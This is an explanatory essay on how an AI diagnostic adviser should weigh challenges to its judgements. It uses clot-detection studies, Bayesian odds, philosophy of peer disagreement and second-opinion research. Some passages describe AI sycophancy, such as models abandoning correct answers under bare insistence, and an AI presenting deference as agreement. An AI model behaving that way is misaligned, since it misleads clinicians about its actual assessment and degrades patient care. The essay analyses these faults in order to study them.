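# When an AI adviser should change its mind: evidence from second opinions, clinician overrides, courts and forecasting

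## What does it mean to revise a judgement well after a challenge?

An AI adviser is a system that gives a judgement, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, to a person who then decides what to do. A challenge is any message that disputes a judgement already given. It may include new evidence, such as a laboratory result, or it may be a bare challenge, such as "are you sure?", which gives no reason and no new fact. The adviser can fail by abandoning a right answer or by keeping a wrong one. Doctors, judges and forecasters faced this problem long before language models existed, and there is a good deal of evidence on how they handle it.

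Suppose an AI reads a chest CT scan and reports a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The radiologist looks at the same images and replies that there is no clot. The patient may go home untreated if the AI backs down and the clot is real, or take blood thinners unnecessarily if the AI's reading prevails and there is no clot.

Which side is more likely to be right depends heavily on the setting. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, Brin, Gilat and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial clot detector over 1,534 heart scans that radiologists at one hospital had already reported. The detector flagged 27. For 17 of those, software that searched the written reports found no mention of a clot, so two readers who knew neither verdict looked at the images again. They confirmed 12 clots and rejected 5. Two of the 12 were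 in fact mentioned in the reports, so the detector was right in 10 of 15 real disagreements. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output and the radiologist's report differed on 546 of 650 scans, and the specialist who reviewed the disputes sided with the report in all but two. An AI adviser that never changed its answer would have been right in most of the clot disputes but almost none of the nodule disputes.

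Even the clot study does not fully match the case above. Those radiologists were examining hearts, and a report that does not mention a clot is weaker evidence than what we have when a radiologist looks again at the marked spot and still sees nothing.

### Four outcomes and two rates

After a challenge, an adviser can keep a right answer, drop a right answer, keep a wrong answer or correct a wrong answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) sets out the same scheme for people who receive advice from a machine. In its set-up, which comes from older research on human advice, a person decides, hears the advice, then decides again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the resulting outcomes as correct self-reliance, over-reliance, correct AI reliance and incorrect self-reliance. In the clot case the AI judges first and the human gives the second view,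 but the same four outcomes apply. Both versions require a record of the first answer, because a correct final answer may be a correction or may simply repeat the first answer. Both also leave out cases where the two sides agreed from the start, because those cases cannot show who relied on whom.

The obvious thing to count is how often the adviser changes its answer. By itself that number says nothing about quality. Suppose two advisers each read the same 100 scans, each gets 70 right, and a radiologist disputes every answer. The question is yes or no, so a challenge is correct exactly when the first answer was wrong. (The figures are invented.)

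| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept | 64 | 49 |
| Right answers dropped | 6 | 21 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 24 | 9 |
| Wrong answers kept | 6 | 21 |
| **Answers changed** | **30** | **30** |
| Retention rate | 64 of 70 (91%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Correction rate | 24 of 30 (80%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Right at the end | 88 | 58 |

Advisers A and B each change 30 answers. Adviser A ends with 18 more right answers than it started with, and adviser B ends with 12 fewer. The retention rate is the share of initially right answers that an adviser keeps after a mistaken challenge, and the correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after a correct challenge. Adviser B changes 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, as it would if it ignored the scan and changed answers at random.

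The rate at which an adviser corrects wrong answers after a challenge and the rate at which it keeps right ones mean little separately. An adviser can keep every right answer by never changing its mind, but then it corrects no errors. If it always changes its answer to a yes-or-no question when challenged, it corrects every error but also loses every right answer.

The combined effect of the two rates depends on how often the adviser was right to begin with. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives the change in accuracy as (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, where *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* is the correction rate and *k* is the share of right answers dropped, or one minus the retention rate. Challenges therefore improve accuracy only while *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). That threshold is about 90% for adviser A and 50% for adviser B. If adviser A did a job where 95% of its first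 answers were right and people disputed all of them, it would lose about four points of accuracy with the same two rates, because it would have few errors to correct and many right answers to drop.

The relevant *a* is also the share of disputed answers that are right, and people do not dispute answers at random. In the heart scans, the detector was right on 22 of its 27 flags (81%), but on only 10 of the 15 (67%) that the radiologist's report disagreed with.

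Published figures sometimes combine changes that correct an answer with changes that make it wrong. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that three older language models behaved sycophantically in 58.19% of cases. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of all cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66%. The paper reports the two separately, but a headline figure that calls both "sycophancy" makes all the changes sound like faults, when about three in four were improvements.

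A single score for good reliance can mislead too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of displaying an AI's advice. People followed good advice or overrode bad advice in 61.8% of cases with the plainest display and 66.9% with the richest. They were no better at telling good advice from bad with the richest display, but they followed the AI more often, and because its advice was right 75% of the time, that was enough to raise the score.

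A raw agreement rate can still be a warning sign. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that if radiologists accept a tool's result 99 times in 100 and the tool is only 95% accurate, someone should talk to them. At least four of the accepted results must be wrong. But a radiologist who accepted exactly 95 in 100 could still have accepted all five wrong results and rejected five correct ones.

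### Sycophancy, stubbornness and calibration

Rates describe an adviser's record, and the faults behind a bad record are errors in weighing evidence. Sycophancy is giving a user's view more weight than the evidence for it warrants, and stubbornness is giving a challenge too little. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for this definition of sycophancy over the more common one, which treats it as a bid for the user's approval. Defining sycophancy by weight is practical because nobody needs to establish the model's motive. It also makes clear that agreeing with a user who has given a good reason is not a fault.

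Testing for only one fault can hide the other, because an adviser that stops giving in to pressure may also have stopped responding to evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for both faults using three different answers: the model's original answer, a wrong answer that the user asserts without support, and a third answer supported by a supplied text, which the test treats as authoritative. A model that switches to the user's answer is sycophantic, one that keeps its original answer is stubborn, and only one that switches to the text's answer has updated properly. A yes-or-no question, such as the one about the clot, cannot separate these outcomes in this way because the model has only one other answer to switch to.

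Moving too little on the evidence and giving in to social pressure can also cancel out. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' stated probabilities with what the rules of probability required. When a model had moved too little on the evidence, social pressure usually brought its answer closer to the correct figure, but only by accident, because giving in added a second fault to its reasoning.

Talk of weight assumes that an adviser has some degree of confidence in its answers, and the four outcomes are too coarse to capture changes in that confidence. An AI that was 95% sure of the clot and is 70% sure after the radiologist's reply has revised its judgement, though its answer is still "clot". Such probabilities can be tested for calibration: an adviser is calibrated if the claims it holds at 70% are true about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. On the heart scans, a detector that put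 95% on every flag the report did not support would have been badly overconfident, since only about two in three of those flags were real. Fifteen cases are too few to fix the right figure, but enough to show that 95% was too high. How far a given disagreement should move the probability can be calculated, and depends on how good each side is.

### Belief and action

Deference in belief means changing one's own estimate because someone else disagrees. Deference in action means letting someone else decide, whether or not one's own estimate has changed. An adviser that tells a radiologist, "I still think it is a clot, and the decision is yours," keeps its estimate but leaves the decision to the person with the authority to make it. Schemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish reliance, which is something a person does, from trust, which is an attitude. On their account, a customer who distrusts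 a bank's adviser may still conclude that following the advice is the best option available.

When an AI presents deference as agreement, information is lost. If it writes "you are right, there is no clot" only because the radiologist outranks it, the next doctor to open the file will think that both the AI and the radiologist concluded there was no clot, when only the radiologist did.

The person in charge can override the advice, meaning decide to act against it, without disputing the estimate. All ten clots that the heart radiologists missed lay in the smaller branches of the lung arteries, and Brin and colleagues note that doctors disagree about how much clots in the very smallest branches matter. A physician could accept that such a clot is there and still decide against blood thinners for a patient who bleeds easily. That decision would give the AI no reason to lower its estimate that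 the clot is there.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into rules for scoring conversations. Under its rules, an adviser should change a supported position in response to new facts or reasoning, but not in response to insistence, distress or status alone. Personal decisions stay with the user, so the adviser may give firm advice but may not make further help conditional on the user obeying it. These rules are compatible because the user can decide how to act without the adviser having to change its view.

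Polite wording doesn't reliably show whether a model has changed its answer. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, began 80% of its replies to a bare challenge with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers.

### Judging a revision by its evidence

Suppose the radiologist replies that the bright spot is a lymph node beside the artery. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues, 2026) shows a scan on which the detector made this kind of error, mistaking lymph nodes near the root of the lung for a clot. An AI that checks the spot, finds the explanation plausible and lowers its estimate has revised well, even if a later scan reveals a clot. If instead the radiologist merely repeats "no clot" in a sharper tone and the AI gives in, it has revised badly, even if there was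 never a clot. Shapira and colleagues judge a revision by the support available when the adviser answered, because good evidence is sometimes misleading and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true.

People find this standard hard to apply. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found that people rate the same decision higher when it turns out well, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of the experiments with 692 people. Participants read about a man with heart pain who could have an operation that would probably help him but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the physician's decision to operate 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias.

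Professional assessors also mark the same reasoning lower when the outcome is bad. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in the Netherlands to mark six written cases. In one, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a pulmonary embolism. The patient recovers half the time and is harmed by the missed clot the other half. Across the six cases, the same reasoning earned an average of 6.26 out of 10 with a good outcome and 5.25 with a bad one, which is below the Dutch pass mark of 6.

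This seems to conflict with using correction and retention rates, which score answers by whether they were right. In a single case, luck can matter more than judgement. Over hundreds of cases, luck largely evens out, and an adviser that weighs evidence properly will, on the whole, keep more right answers and correct more wrong ones. The rates are therefore a fair test of an adviser, though a poor one of any single revision. They also detect an adviser that gives in to challenges and is sometimes right by luck, provided that the test includes mistaken challenges as well as correct ones.

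Judgements are scored against a reference standard, which is the best available verdict on the right answer. The phrase "best available" comes from the reporting rules for diagnostic studies, as quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Diagnosis of Pediatric Bacterial Pneumonia*. That review found little agreement on what the standard for childhood pneumonia should be. In most diagnostic studies, nobody can establish the true condition with certainty. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* points out that these studies therefore measure agreement between the test and the standard.

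The standard used to decide who was right can bias a comparison between an AI and a radiologist. Tudi and colleagues used the consensus of three senior radiologists and excluded the cases on which the three could not agree. This makes scoring simpler, but it probably removes the scans on which a challenge would be hardest to answer. Brin and colleagues did not re-examine the scans that the AI and the radiology report had both called negative, so they could not detect any clot that both had missed.

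### Why medicine, courts and forecasting

People in medicine, law and forecasting make the same kinds of judgement repeatedly, and they keep records of who disputed them and what happened next. The fields differ in how well anyone can know afterwards which judgement was right. A forecast usually has a clear answer once its date arrives. In medicine, a fresh reading or the patient's later course often gives a good answer. An appeal court mostly replaces one judgement with another, and the facts that would show which court was right may never surface.

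Unlike these professionals, an AI adviser often cannot check who is challenging it. A radiologist who disputes a colleague's reading has a known track record, and the colleague can ask about the disagreement in person. The AI talks to a great many people, any of whom can type "I am a radiologist" or claim that a tool returned a certain result. Shapira and colleagues found that when a user merely reported a lookup tool's answer, most of the models they tested moved nearly as far as when the tool itself returned it. An adviser that gives way to such claims will do so even when they are false. But the user may also have relevant facts that the AI lacks, such as an earlier scan or how the patient looks, so an adviser that discounts every claim it cannot verify will lose some of its best evidence.

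## How far should a disagreement move an adviser?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the move once the adviser knows how reliable the other party is. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. An AI that is 80% sure of answer A, a clot, over answer B, no clot, holds odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, on A. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is:

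new odds on A = old odds on A × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose an independent colleague, who is right 75% of the time whether or not there is a clot, says there is no clot. The colleague would say this on 75% of scans without a clot and 25% of scans with one, so the odds of a clot fall by a factor of 3, from 4 to 4/3. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability, which falls from 80% to 57%. The AI should be much less sure than it was, but it should still answer "clot".

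A colleague who is right 90% of the time favours B by a ratio of 9. The odds of a clot fall to 4/9, a probability of 31%, so the AI should change its answer. A colleague who is right 80% of the time would bring the AI to exactly 50%. On a question with two answers, an adviser should therefore switch when the other party's reliability is higher than its own confidence, provided both figures are accurate and the judgements are independent.

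A single reliability figure can hide two different error rates. Suppose the colleague misses 25% of real clots but reports a clot on only 5% of clean scans. If the colleague reports no clot, the ratio is 95/25, or 3.8, and the AI's probability of a clot falls to 51%. If the colleague reports a clot, the ratio is 75/5, or 15, and the probability rises to 98%. The reliability figure must also fit the kind of scan in dispute. Someone who is right on 90% of all scans may be right on only 70% of the faint ones that cause disagreements, and at 70% the AI should lower its probability only to 63% and keep its answer.

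### What a bare challenge is worth

"Are you sure?" gives no reason, but it can still be evidence if people ask it more often when the answer is wrong. Its likelihood ratio is the share of wrong answers that get the question divided by the share of right answers that get it. Suppose an AI is 80% confident in answer A. If people ask equally often whether the answer is right or wrong, perhaps because a supervisor told them to query everything, the ratio is 1 and the AI should stay at 80%. If they ask after 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, the ratio is 2. The odds on A then fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the AI's confidence falls to 67%.

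With the same figures, people leave 40% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones unquestioned, so an adviser's confidence in an answer that nobody questions should rise from 80% to 87.5%. A bare challenge would justify changing an answer held at 80% only if people questioned wrong answers more than four times as often as right ones. Even then, if there were more than two possible answers, the challenge would not show which of the others to choose.

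In the heart scans that Brin and colleagues studied, the radiologists' reports failed to mention a clot for 10 of the detector's 22 correct flags and for all 5 of its false ones. A report was therefore 2.2 times as likely to omit the clot when the flag was false as when it was correct. This makes an omission about as strong as evidence against the flag as the more informative bare challenge above, though with only five false flags the ratio is very uncertain.

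Users often ask "are you sure?" several times. A repeat is usually weaker evidence of an error than the first question, because worried or stubborn people ask again whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose that, among people who have asked once, 90% ask again when the answer is wrong and 80% when it is right. The second question then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125 and lowers the AI's confidence from 67%, where the first question left it, to 64%. The small difference between the two rates could come from people whose doubts the AI's explanation settled. If every question had a ratio of 2, the AI's confidence would fall to 67%, then 50%, then 33%, and anyone could overturn a well-supported answer by asking three times. If a second message contains a new fact, that fact needs its own likelihood ratio.

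### Shared training and shared evidence

If two colleagues each have a 75% success rate and both say B, their verdicts would lower the AI's confidence in its answer to 31% if they were independent. But if the second colleague reaches the same answer as the first half the time for reasons unconnected with the scan, and judges independently the other half, the two verdicts have a combined likelihood ratio of 4.2 instead of 9. The AI's confidence should then fall to 49%, only 8 points lower than after hearing from the first colleague alone.

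Advisers can make the same mistakes without copying each other. Two radiologists whose teacher taught them to dismiss a certain kind of shadow will both dismiss it when it is a clot. AI models trained on much the same data may also share errors, so agreement among three of them could be little more evidence than one model's answer.

Conversation between the colleagues also causes double counting. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, describe two people who are each 60% sure of a claim, compare notes and both rise to 69%. A third person, who starts at 80%, then hears from both. Treating the two 69% figures as independent would take this person to 95%. The correct figure is 90%, because both reports already include both original opinions. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by giving each report half weight, taking the square root of its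 odds before multiplying. Five colleagues whose opinions are worth those of three independent people would each get a weight of three fifths. Finding the right weights is hard, and Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula can do it.

How far the AI should move also depends on how much its evidence overlaps with the colleague's. Suppose the colleague has read the same scan just as competently, has also seen an earlier scan, unavailable to the AI, that shows the same spot, and is now 75% sure that there is no clot. The AI should adopt the colleague's figure and put the chance of a clot at 25%, because that figure already takes the new scan into account. Multiplying its own odds by the colleague's, as in the calculation for an independent colleague, would count the new scan twice and give 57%.

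If the AI has information that the colleague lacks, it should adjust the colleague's estimate for that information before using it. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) gives the example of a man who trusts his weather forecaster but has secretly been seeding the clouds. He should believe what the forecaster would believe if she knew about the seeding. An AI with a laboratory result that the colleague hasn't read is in the same position, and the quickest solution is to tell the colleague about the result.

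### When the colleague has seen the first answer

A second opinion is blinded if the person giving it doesn't know the first. Many second opinions are not blinded, and at least one trial has found that seeing the first answer sways second readers. Suppose that the colleague with a 75% success rate sees the AI's answer of "clot" before judging, and gives way in a third of the cases where they would have disagreed, equally often whether their own view was right or wrong.

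| Colleague's verdict | If there is a clot | If there is no clot | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: "clot" | 75% | 25% | 3 for a clot |
| Blinded: "no clot" | 25% | 75% | 3 against |
| AI's answer visible: "clot" | 83.3% | 50% | 1.67 for a clot |
| AI's answer visible: "no clot" | 16.7% | 50% | 3 against |

Agreement is now much weaker evidence. It raises the AI's estimate from 80% to only 87%, instead of 92%, because some of the people who agree had privately seen no clot. Disagreement is still as strong as before. Each column has a third fewer dissenters, so the ratio of dissenters between the columns is still 3, and the AI should still lower its estimate to 57%.

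A colleague who has seen the AI's answer disagrees less often, disputing 50% of its false clots where a blinded colleague would have disputed 75%. If people give way mainly when they are unsure of their own view, the remaining disagreements are stronger evidence. If half of the mistaken dissenters and a quarter of the correct ones give way, a disagreement is 4.5 times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right, and it lowers the AI's confidence to 47%. An adviser should therefore give less weight to agreement from someone who has read its answer, but take their disagreement at least as seriously as a blinded colleague's.

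### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly argued about the case in which two people who are equally good at a task examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. They call such people epistemic peers. In our example, the peer would be a colleague who is right 80% of the time. If that colleague says B, the odds calculation puts the AI's confidence in its own answer at 50%.

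Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, uses a restaurant bill to make that result intuitive. Two friends work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Over the years they have been right equally often when they disagreed, and neither is unusually tired or drunk tonight. Christensen holds that each should be roughly as confident in the other's figure as in their own.

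This is the equal weight view, and Elga's main argument for it uses a long series of horse races. Two friends of equal ability keep disagreeing about which horse won, and nobody tells them the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right in every dispute, that person could conclude after a hundred disputes that the friend had been wrong about 70 times and was a worse judge. Elga considers this absurd, because the only evidence for it would be their disagreements.

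Despite its name, Elga's rule covers unequal parties as well as equal ones. When an adviser learns of a disagreement, its confidence that it is right should equal the probability it would have given, before working through the case, to being right in a dispute of this kind. If an AI is right on 80% of 1,000 scans and an independent colleague on 75%, only the AI is right on 200 of them and only the colleague on 150. The AI is therefore right in 200 of 350 disputes, or 57%, the same figure that the odds gave. A hospital that records past disputes could calculate this number directly, without estimating anyone's likelihood ratio.

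That record has to be about disputes, because two people who are equally reliable overall may not be equally likely to be right when they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes a likelihood peer, who is as likely as you to judge a question correctly, from a conditional peer, who is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree. In one of its examples, someone who is very confident that global warming is happening thinks a friend is just as likely to judge the matter correctly, but would be 95% sure that the friend was the mistaken one if the friend denied it. In another, two students disagree about homework problems, and each is right in 40% of the disputes while both are wrong in the other 20%. When a question has more than two possible answers, then, giving both views equal weight can mean giving each a less than 50% chance of being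 right.

Christensen disputes the idea that two people who disagree can both be reasonable in keeping their views. In his example, two doctors have the same facts about a seriously ill patient but weigh simplicity and fit with the data differently, so one is 65% sure of theory A and the other is 65% sure of theory B. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. He argues that it would be strange for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the colleague's opposite view has just as much support.

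Christensen's *Disagreement as Evidence* describes a principle called Independence, which requires someone assessing another person's opinion to set aside the reasoning that led to their own. This rules out the obvious way to resist equal weight, which is to use the disputed answer against the person who disputes it: "My friend is usually as good as I am, but our share is $43 and she says $45, so this time she is wrong." An AI would break the principle if it dismissed the radiologist because "the scan shows a clot."

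If you calculate that a modest dinner costs $28 and your friend says $280, you can surely stand firm. Elga argues that this is consistent with giving both opinions equal weight, because people know in advance that an answer they find absurd is usually wrong. That knowledge is part of the circumstances of the dispute and doesn't depend on the calculation itself. If your friend finds your answer equally absurd, and each side has been right in half of such disputes in the past, you should again be 50% confident that you are right.

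Christensen gives a harder case, in which you work out the bill on paper, check it by another method and confirm it several times with a calculator. Intuitively, a friend's disagreement should then barely move you, and the odds partly explain why. An AI that was 99% confident after such checks would drop only to 97% when the colleague with a 75% success rate disagreed. If the friend has checked just as carefully, Christensen suggests that somebody is probably joking, lying or impaired, because two people who really did all this would almost never differ. You can rule those things out for yourself more easily than for your friend. An AI has less reason to favour its own answer on these grounds, since it may be a poor judge of its own malfunctions.

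Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects equal weight because it leaves out the evidence that the two people were judging. Suppose an AI is 80% sure that a scan shows a clot, an equally reliable reader is 20% sure, and the scan in fact supports 20%. Equal weight tells both to move to 50%, even though the reader judged the scan correctly and the AI badly misread it. On Kelly's total evidence view, both the scan and the two opinions count, so the AI should end between 20% and 50%. If the scan instead supports 80%, the AI should end between 50% and 80%. Kelly gives no formula for where in the range it should end.

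Kelly adds a case in which both people are wrong. The evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one person believes 70% and the other 90%. Splitting the difference would take them both to 80%, and Kelly doubts that two unreasonable opinions can become reasonable just because the people holding them learned what the other thought. Multiplying their odds would take them to 95%, even further from what the evidence supports.

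Kelly thinks that even someone who read the evidence correctly should take other people's opinions into account. He describes a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom says it is unsound. The mathematician should lose some confidence, because even people who reason perfectly cannot be certain that they have done so. Kelly accepts that the opinions of enough independent peers will outweigh the original evidence. Elga accepts this too, and says that someone who gets one answer to a sum should switch if 99 equally able people independently get another.

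Kelly's view is difficult for an AI adviser to apply because the adviser would need to know which side read the scan properly, which is what the two sides dispute. An AI that is 80% confident cannot tell from that figure whether Kelly would have it stop above 50% or go below. If it is right in half of its disputes with equals, 50% is the calibrated figure, and an AI that stopped at 65% every time would be overconfident. It could do better only by finding a feature, such as the sharpness of the image, that separates the disputes in which it tends to be right from those in which it tends to be wrong. Elga's rule lets it use such a feature, as long as the feature is not the disputed reading itself.

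But Kelly is right that comparing opinions cannot correct a shared misreading, so a disagreement is a good reason to re-examine the evidence before settling on a number. If the AI looks at the spot again and finds the outline of a lymph node, that is new evidence and may matter more than anyone's track record. Running the same analysis on the same image would add little, for the same reason that repeating a challenge does.

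### Why agreement can raise confidence

Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule for people who know each other's degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, but not the reasons for them. If one person gives a claim probability *p* and the other gives it *q*, both should move to

*pq* ÷ (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

This amounts to multiplying the two sets of odds. George Boole published the formula in 1857, and Easwaran and colleagues call their version Upco, for "updating on the credences of others". The formula treats a stated credence as a track record, so a colleague who is 75% sure of B has the same effect as one who says B and is right 75% of the time. The table compares it with simple averaging for an AI that starts out 80% sure of a clot.

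| Colleague's opinion | Upco | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of no clot | 31% | 45% |
| 80% sure of no clot | 50% | 50% |
| 75% sure of no clot | 57% | 52.5% |
| Undecided | 80% | 65% |
| 75% sure of a clot | 92% | 77.5% |
| 80% sure of a clot | 94% | 80% |

The biggest differences are in the lower half. When an independent colleague is 75% sure of a clot, averaging lowers the AI's confidence even though the colleague also thinks a clot is likely. Upco raises it to 92%, higher than either of them started. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy. Christensen defends the same result with two doctors who independently work out the same drug dose, one with 97% confidence and the other with 96%. It would be odd for the first to become less sure on hearing the second's answer, and Upco gives about 99.9%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that agreement should probably raise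 your confidence if the others are more confident than you were, but in Christensen's example the second doctor is less confident and still provides good support.

How much an adviser's confidence should rise when a second opinion agrees depends on how much information the two opinions share. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends in Southern California who all know that 80% of days are sunny. If each is therefore 80% sure of sun on Saturday, they learn nothing from each other's opinions and should all stay at 80%. The same applies to an AI and a radiologist who are both at 80% only because they know that four in five such flags turn out to be clots. Dividing out the shared starting odds ensures that they count only once.

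Synergy also needs a limit when the question is partly about chance. Suppose a coin comes from an urn that contains fair coins and coins that land heads two times in three, and two people with separate information about the urn each put heads at 60%. Upco gives 69%, which is impossible because no coin in the urn has a chance of heads above 67%. Their information is about which kind of coin they have. Applying Upco to that question and then calculating the chance of heads gives about 62%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) reports a related result by Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own.

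### When averaging is good enough

One fault of averaging probabilities is that the result depends on the order in which evidence arrives, which matters a good deal in a long conversation. Suppose the AI puts the probability of a clot at 80% and the colleague puts it at 25%. The AI also receives a laboratory result, unknown to the colleague, that favours "no clot" by a ratio of 3 to 1. If the AI averages first and then updates on the laboratory result, it ends at 27%. If it updates on the laboratory result first, it ends at 41%. Multiplying the odds gives 31% in either order.

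Even so, averaging is often close. It matches Upco when two people are equally confident of opposite answers, which Easwaran and colleagues point out is the case philosophers discuss most. In the clot example, it is off by less than five points when the colleague is 75% sure there is no clot. Averaging is also safer when two advisers who agree share most of their evidence. If the AI and a second model are both at 80% for exactly the same reasons, the average correctly stays at 80%, while Upco gives 94%. In the coin example, the average of 60% is closer to the right answer than Upco's 69%. Averaging fails badly when independent people agree, or when one person has much stronger evidence than the other.

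The case for averaging is much better for quantities. Kelly describes two equally reliable thermometers, one showing 68 degrees and the other 72, and says that the two readings deserve equal trust. If their errors are independent and follow a bell-shaped distribution, and there is no other information about the temperature, Bayes' rule gives the midpoint, 70. The typical error of the average is about 29% smaller than that of either thermometer alone. If the thermometers tend to err in the same direction, the reduction is smaller, about 13% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

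The same arithmetic applies when two doctors estimate the size of a tumour. Ideally, the more accurate doctor's estimate should get more weight, in inverse proportion to the square of each doctor's typical error. An adviser seldom knows those errors exactly, but a rough idea is often enough to tell whether an equal average would help. If both parties are unbiased and their errors are independent, the average tends to be more accurate than the adviser's own estimate whenever the other party's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the adviser's. Moving halfway towards someone noticeably less accurate can therefore still improve the estimate, although people usually give advice less weight than that.

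## What do second opinions in diagnosis show?

To decide how far to change its mind, an adviser needs to know how often its challenger is right when the two disagree. Doctors routinely check one another's diagnoses, but most studies of second opinions measure how often the second doctor's conclusion differed from the first's, not how often the second doctor was right.

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compared the referral diagnosis with the final diagnosis for 286 patients sent from primary care to the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that receives many referrals. The two were the same in 12% of cases. In 66% the final diagnosis was a more precise version of the original, and in 21% it was distinctly different. If a family doctor writes "unexplained anaemia" and the hospital finds a bleeding ulcer, the family doctor has made no mistake, and this case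 would presumably fall among the 66%. A Mayo Clinic press release nevertheless treated the mismatch as a measure of diagnostic error.

Best Doctors, a second-opinion service that some American employers offer their staff, produced a much larger set of cases. Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015), in *Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program*, analysed 6,791 of them. The service's specialists confirmed the diagnosis in 56.8% of cases, clarified it in 17% and changed it in 14.8%. They changed the diagnosis, the treatment or both for more than 40% of patients.

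*Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) reviewed the records of all 173 patients who visited a hospital clinic in Utrecht for a second opinion over about two years. The clinic made a new diagnosis in 13% of them. *Predictive factors of diagnostic and therapeutic divergence in a nationwide cohort* examined 1,552 cases that patients had put to experts through a French website. The expert diverged from the first doctor in 32.3% of all cases, 24.7% of those involving orthopaedic complaints and 60.4% of those involving endometriosis. A case was divergent if either the diagnosis or the treatment differed, so two doctors who agree that a woman has fibroids but disagree about operating count the same as two who diagnose different diseases.

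*Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies, 17 of which compared the first and second opinions. The results varied widely by specialty and by what the researchers compared. In one group of lung cancer patients, the opinions differed on 9% of diagnoses, 13% of cancer stages and 37% of treatment recommendations. A July 2026 review, *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, found reports of changes in up to 69% of cases.

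### Why a disagreement rate is not an error rate

These percentages don't measure how often the first doctor was wrong, because people whose first diagnosis was right, and who got better, have little reason to ask for another. In the Best Doctors cases, 22.5% of patients came because their symptoms had not improved. Selection was even stronger in Utrecht, where 147 of the 173 patients arrived with no diagnosis. The clinic found one for 21 of them, and only 2 of the 26 patients who already had a diagnosis left with a different one. So the 13% consists almost entirely of first diagnoses rather than corrections of another doctor's diagnosis.

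The second doctor also tends to know more. The Utrecht clinic ordered scans or X-rays for about half of its patients and sent 36% of them to other specialists. Its diagnoses typically took 64 days, on top of a typical gap of 97 days since the patient's last visit to the previous doctor, and an illness can become easier to recognise in that time. When a new MRI scan leads the second doctor to overturn a diagnosis, the first doctor may still have judged the earlier evidence well. The clinic's internists also knew to look for a trapped nerve in the abdominal wall, a condition that doctors often miss and that accounted for four of the 23 new diagnoses.

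The second opinion can also be the wrong one. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers on the Best Doctors study, pointed out in MPR News' *Second opinions are often sought, but their value isn't clear* that the real diagnosis might be the first, the second or neither. Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of cases, although each is wrong on only 20%, and the first doctor will be right in half of the disputes. If the two share their errors, they will disagree less often than either is wrong.

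Some studies use the second opinion as the standard, which hides any errors in it. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists at a melanoma clinic re-examined 121 skin growths that other pathologists had already diagnosed. (A pathologist diagnoses disease from tissue under a microscope, and a dermatopathologist specialises in skin.) Their diagnosis differed in 56% of cases and was radically different in 25%. The specialists were probably right more often, since they had more experience and worked with a team that had examined the patients. But the study treated their verdict as final, so the comparison could not have favoured the first pathologist.

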